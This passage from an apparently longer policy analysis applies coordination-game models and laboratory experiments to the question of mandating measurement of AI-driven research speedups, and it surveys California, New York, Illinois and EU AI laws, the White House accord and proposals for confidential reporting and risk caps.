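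When there are several equilibria, a regulator's recommendation can also have an effect even if the regulator can't enforce it. If the regulator published a middling figure and called on all developers to slow, each would want to comply as long as it expected the others to. With a single threshold, the same call would change nothing unless it also changed the evidence or the payoffs. However, a prominent company could coordinate the industry on racing just as well by announcing that it would race. A developer that gained a lot from racing while its rivals slowed would also ignore the regulator, because it would no longer be in a coordination game.

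### Sharing results only within the industry

Developers might accept a mandate more readily if a regulator collected their results in confidence and returned an industry average. This would hide commercially sensitive figures from outsiders, but the average would still be public among the developers if they all received it and each knew that the others had it.

Required measurement can even produce multiple equilibria more easily than a published measurement does, if developers see the average of their results. If four developers' measurements have independent errors and a precision of 4 each, their average has a precision of 16. The average already includes each developer's own result, so all four hold the same belief about θ once they see it. If T = 0.5, the prior is flat, and each developer is too small to decide the outcome alone, then all slowing and all racing are both equilibria for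 any average between 0 and 1.

The regulator could avoid this by adding a small, separate random error to the figure it gives each developer. Each developer would still learn the average almost exactly, but none would know the precise figures the others had seen. If the developers' shared prior were weak, the model would again have a single threshold. But the regulator would have to explain why it was deliberately adding error to official statistics, and developers could undo the effect by comparing their figures.

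The government could also keep the average to itself. Developers would then learn only from their own measurements, while the government could use the average to prepare for faster progress or decide whether to intervene. This gives the government most of what it needs from a mandate and prevents the problems of publication from affecting developers' decisions, as long as the figure doesn't leak.

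### Measuring again only where it helps

In Liao and Szkup's model, the second measurement leaves the threshold unchanged because it leads some developers that had planned to slow down to race instead. Liao and Szkup show that a planner who wants the lowest possible threshold would give the second signal only to players who would otherwise not act. In the slowing game, these are the developers whose first result would lead them to race.

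When T = 0.5 and the two signals are equally precise, half the developers in the borderline case plan to slow after their first result and aren't measured again. The other half are measured again, and a quarter of them, one-eighth of all developers, get a combined result high enough to change their minds. The share that slows is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the threshold for θ falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The rule lowers the threshold by less when T is further from one half. By the same calculation, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.48 at T = 0.6, and from 0.80 to 0.71 at T = 0.8.

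More measurements lower the threshold further. If the regulator keeps remeasuring developers that would still race and stops as soon as one would slow, the threshold at T = 0.5 is 0.31 with up to three measurements, 0.18 with up to ten, and 0.06 with up to a hundred. Liao and Szkup prove that as the number of signals grows without limit, the threshold falls to the bottom of the range, where a slowdown works only if every developer joins.

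The rule exploits random error. A developer measured often enough will almost certainly get a run of high results eventually, and the regulator then stops requiring measurements. No developer is misled, since each judges its own results correctly. But a company asked to measure again only because its first result was reassuring would have good reason to call the process rigged. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent, so repeating the same biased test would achieve much less.

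Whether the lower threshold is worth having depends on how a slowdown at θ = 0.4 affects the public. The planner in the theorem tries only to make joint action succeed as often as possible and ignores the cost of measuring.

Liao and Szkup conclude that the policy also cannot work unless the regulator sees each developer's first result. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to avoid a second test could claim that its first result was alarming. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to place within the company might see enough to check such a claim, if they were allowed to tell the regulator.

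The threshold reaches 0.375 only if developers that plan to slow don't measure again, and many of them would want to. In the earlier example, where a second measurement costs 5% of the sum at stake, developers with first results slightly above the threshold pay for one, which leads 7.5% of all developers to switch from slowing to racing. If the regulator pays for everyone below the threshold to measure again but cannot stop the others, the share that slows is 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.55, and the threshold falls only to 0.45. To lower it further, a safety law would have to forbid worried companies from measuring again, which is hard to imagine.

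### What people did when precision was for sale

Szkup and Trevino, in *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, tested the theory in a lab at New York University. Across 15 sessions, 292 students played 50 rounds each in fixed pairs. Each player chose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky option, corresponding to slowing, that cost 18 tokens. The risky option paid θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, it succeeded only if both players chose it. θ was random, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50.

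In the main sessions, 84 of the students first bought a private signal from a menu of six. The most precise had a standard deviation of 1 and cost 6 tokens, and the least precise had a standard deviation of 20 and cost 1. The theory predicted that both players would pay 2 tokens for a signal with a standard deviation of 10, then take the risk if the signal was above 28.31. The signal with a standard deviation of 10 was the most popular choice, with 37% of purchases in the last 25 rounds.

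The pair would earn the most by taking the risk whenever θ was above 18. A player who thought the partner equally likely to choose either option would need θ to be above 36. The theory predicts that thresholds approach 36 as signals become very precise, so players who buy better signals should be more cautious. The experiment corresponds to the case of the alarmed developers because the prior mean of 50 is high relative to the cost of joining. The table gives the average thresholds for pairs that chose similar precisions and for students who could not choose their precision.

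| Precision of signals | Theory | Bought, threshold inferred from choices | Bought, threshold stated by the player | Assigned by the experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34–35 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 27.4 |
| Medium | 28–32 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Low | 19–23 | 50.7 | 32.1 | 36.2 |

In every set of sessions, students with the most precise signals had the lowest thresholds, although the theory predicted they would have the highest. Their thresholds moved towards the efficient level of 18. Results for the low- and medium-precision groups were less consistent. The 50.7 comes from a small group whose thresholds varied widely, and in the other two columns the medium-precision group was more cautious than the low-precision group.

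Another 22 students saw θ exactly. In theory, a pair with perfect shared information could either take the risk together or play safe at any θ between 18 and 100. More than three-quarters of these students used a threshold of exactly 18.

Szkup and Trevino assigned signals instead of selling them, to check whether students had taken more risks to recover the price of an expensive signal. Students with precise signals still had the lowest thresholds. A model of players who reason only a few steps ahead didn't explain the results either, because it predicted that nobody would pay for better information.

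Two later papers replace that working paper and offer explanations. In Szkup and Trevino's *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, roughly a third of subjects bought more precision than the theory predicted, a third bought the predicted level and a third bought less, mostly from the first rounds. Those who bought the most were also the most eager to coordinate, and they earned more than the theory predicted despite paying more. This self-selection would weaken the case for a mandate, because a government that makes a company buy a better instrument can't also make it as eager to coordinate as those that buy one willingly.

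The experiments with assigned signals match a mandate more closely. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino asked subjects what they expected their partners to do. Subjects with precise signals were too optimistic that their partner would take the risk, and subjects with noisy signals were too pessimistic. Their beliefs about θ were accurate on average, especially with precise signals. The paper suggests that these results could support more transparency in financial regulation, since lenders with better information might be less afraid that others will withdraw.

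If developers behaved like these students, a private mandate would lower the threshold even among the alarmed, for whom the theory predicts a rise. Publication can create several equilibria, but the experiment makes that look less dangerous, because most students who could see θ settled on the better one. However, the students played 50 rounds with the same partner and learned the result of each, while developers may get only one try. Students who chose the safe option also earned nothing extra when their partner took the risk, so the experiment had no equivalent of taking the lead by racing. Szkup and Trevino also note that coordination is easier with few players, and that earlier experiments in which everyone knew the payoffs often ended in coordination failure.

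In the experiments with number choices, Szkup and Trevino report that subjects relied too heavily on their private signals when they played with a partner, but not when they played alone. If developers also trust their own measurements too much, a published figure will influence them less than the theory predicts, whether that influence is good or bad.

A regulator could also publish the names of the developers that have measured and keep the results confidential. *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) tested something similar with pairs of players who had to contribute enough to pay for a shared benefit, without knowing how much was enough. Letting players buy private signals about the required amount raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, with all the gains going to those who bought. When players could also see whether their partner had bought a signal, the success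 rate rose by another 11 points, mainly in pairs where both had bought. A public list would show each developer that its rivals were taking the question seriously, without adding a precise shared estimate of θ. Developers would learn less from the list if measurement were compulsory, because complying shows nothing about a company's intentions.

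## What laws and pledges now require developers to measure

We know of no law or pledge that requires a developer to measure how much AI speeds up its research. The closest rules require developers to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and some of these rules cover models that a company uses only internally. A large speedup would be relevant to such an assessment, but a developer could complete one without estimating the speedup.

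| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | What developers must assess | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Dangerous capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models | Mainly the regulator |
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk, against thresholds the developer chooses | The public for released models, the regulator for internal use |
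| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California | The public for release reports, the regulator for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | The public for safety frameworks, the regulator for internal use |
| California SB 813 | Signed; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Nothing | The state sees auditors' methods, not their findings |
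| California AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Nothing | The audited company |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Internal controls | The company and its auditor, as far as we know |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Not specified | The company and its evaluators |

If these instruments covered research speedups, the threshold model's predictions would depend on the last column. Results that stay with the developer slightly lower the slowing threshold if developers doubt that self-acceleration is strong, and slightly raise it if they are already alarmed. Results that only a regulator also sees don't change what rivals believe about θ, but they let the government prepare or intervene. Published results can move the threshold far in either direction, and a very precise published result can make the outcome depend on what developers expect of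 each other.

### California's confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use internally.

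The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A tenfold research speedup would not count as a catastrophic risk unless it made such an incident more likely.

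Each company chooses its own thresholds and methods. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but nothing in the operative sections would make two companies' assessments comparable.

SB 53 also requires each large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The developer's framework must explain how it approaches internal risks, but the developer can decide how deep the assessment goes. The reporting duty doesn't require it to measure anything in particular, so if it never estimates its research speedup, it has no estimate to summarise.

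The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them. State officials may pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

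Confidentiality probably gives developers more reason to assess themselves. In the earlier example of a test that costs 1, a developer gains 2.1 by testing if it may hide a bad result, but loses if it must publish every result. Under SB 53, a developer can announce a good result about internal use and send a bad one only to the state. Testing is still worthwhile unless the developer would lose more than about 3.7 from officials' reaction to a bad result, which has a 30% chance. SB 53 doesn't penalise a developer for a bad result, so that loss is probably small. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might limit how selective a developer can be in public.

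SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework committed it to testing whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, the attorney general could sue it for skipping the test. A company could avoid this by writing a vaguer framework, and it could drop an existing commitment if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

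The law protects employees who report dangers only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who found an alarming speedup figure would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

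For measurement, the most important difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53 is who can add requirements later. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that can adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act. The office might be able to require an estimate of research speedup as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, although a company could argue that this goes beyond the Act. SB 53 mentions regulations only as a way to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

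Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of internal risks and must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days for most incidents.

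Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits, so they test whether a company has met its obligations. If a company's framework doesn't promise to measure research speed, the auditor probably has nothing to check on that point. If it does, the auditor could catch errors like the misreported staff survey that METR found in Anthropic's risk report.

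A federal challenge could weaken these requirements. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could conflict with that effort. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Auditing laws without compulsory audits

California's two auditing laws, both signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as the country's first framework for independent assessment of AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage a verifier or undergo an audit.

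By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the metrics and methods they propose to use. Designated organizations must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their methods, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

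SB 813 could still help settle how to measure a research speedup. The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. These groups could agree on a common trial design or set of survey questions, although the law doesn't direct them to. If someone sued a developer over harm from a model, a court could consider that the developer had passed an audit to one of those standards, which gives developers some reason to pay for audits. The law doesn't make a developer liable just for ignoring a standard, so it creates less pressure than a negligence rule that covers dangers a company should have known about.

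From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to sell the audits it covers, and they must be independent of the companies they examine. According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it. Any evidence about research speed would therefore be private, and the company could avoid producing it by not ordering the audit.

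### Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, test them adversarially and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). These duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, finalised in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. The code lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk. Signatories report on their models to the European AI Office but don't have to publish the full reports.

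A company can assess that ability by testing a model on research tasks, without measuring how much faster its own research has become. The Act also requires some disclosure of the computing power used for the models it covers, according to Chan and colleagues, but a company can use much more computing power without any speedup from AI.

Mehta, a researcher at the MATS programme in Berkeley, points to another gap. The Act imposes some duties during development, but tools that a company builds only for its own use remain largely unregulated. A developer could therefore use its strongest model to speed up its research for months before European rules applied to the model, or indefinitely if it never released it.

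### The White House accord and the companies' pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. As far as we know, it sets no standard for measuring research speed and gives no one outside a company the right to see its auditor's findings.

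Anthropic has promised to place outside evaluators within the company, and they could learn more than any auditor working under these laws. They might see the raw ratings behind Anthropic's index of AI-led research and could ask researchers how they would have worked without AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September that his company would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

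As reported, neither pledge commits the company to have its speedup measured, and neither includes terms for what the evaluators may publish. If a company could veto publication, as Anthropic could with METR's review, it could keep the evaluators' findings private. If the evaluators could report freely to a government, the pledges would produce evidence that only regulators see and make it harder for a developer to fake claims about its own results.

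*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, calls for tools that could be used to pace AI development. These tools would need some measure of pace, but the letter can't require companies to provide one.

### Proposals for confidential reporting

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for companies to report automation metrics confidentially, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They name four metrics governments could collect: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subverting research, the division of computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

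They rate the first and third metrics as highly sensitive and the others as at least moderately sensitive, so companies would be unlikely to publish them unprompted. But all four metrics concern how research is done, not how fast it goes. A government that received them could see automation spreading through the industry and still not know whether research had sped up by a factor of 1.2 or 3. The list doesn't include trials comparing people with and without AI.

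Companies would also be reporting on themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data using a standard protocol, particularly for staff surveys. An outside organisation could have followed up with every respondent to Anthropic's February survey, not just those who gave higher answers.

When there are few companies, publishing only an aggregate figure protects them less than it seems to. Rivals, whose reactions the companies worry about, can combine it with their own figures to learn more than the public can. Suppose a regulator publishes the average research speedup of three developers as 2. A developer that reported 1.4 can work out that its two rivals average 2.3. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure.

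Mehta proposes a fuller system, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Company staff, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send structured reports on internal AI systems to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to working groups of experts. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a system was slipping out of control, security breaches and alignment failures, but not research speedup. The system would start as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two American agencies Mehta has in mind can currently compel companies to report.

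The proposal also includes a public index of how fast the industry is advancing. The index would track changes in the scores of each leading company's models. Each score would be the model's training compute multiplied by ratings of how autonomous it is and how widely it reaches into other systems, supplemented by test results. When the index rose quickly, officials could require more testing, tighter security or slower deployment, much as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom.

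Such an index would be public evidence, but a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its developers' own research. Buying more chips would raise it even if AI contributed nothing to that research. If AI made researchers more productive, the index would reflect this only later, through the models they build.

In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes 23 recommendations on automated AI research from IFP, a think tank. The first of their seven categories is transparency into that research. Clark also argues that any attempt to slow AI development would need ways to share and verify information about it.

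### Third-party assessors and rules that avoid the speedup

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month, for example at 1%, with third-party assessors judging whether a company exceeds the cap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce this and other proposals. For the cap, the regulator would have to observe the hazard itself. Nobody has measured even how much safety research reduces that hazard, so the assessors would rely heavily on judgement.

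They would also need to know how fast a company was moving. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from each advance in capability, whatever its speed. If each new generation of models carries a 6% chance of catastrophe and takes 12 months, the risk is about 0.5% a month, which is within the cap. If AI shortens a generation to four months, the risk rises to about 1.5% a month, and the company must slow down or make its models safer. For this calculation, the assessors would need only the company's actual pace, which is easier to measure than how fast it would have gone without AI.

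A cap would work differently from the mandates in the threshold model. A company that exceeded it would have to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, so its expectations about them would no longer matter. But the assessors' findings would then have the same effect as a pledge with a trigger, giving the company a reason to show the assessors as little as possible. The assessors would therefore need compulsory access to records and staff.

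Another of the AI Futures Project's options would limit self-acceleration without anyone having to estimate it. Companies would be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for capability research. On Gan's full-speed path, AI makes research ten times faster at the end of an 18-month takeoff period than at the start, with the same computing power. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, his formulas imply that the best model available nine months before the end makes research only about 1.5 times faster than at the start.

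To enforce this rule, a regulator would need to know which models a company's researchers were using. OpenAI has published a record of how computing power shifted in August between Astra-class models and others, which suggests that it already tracks something close to this.
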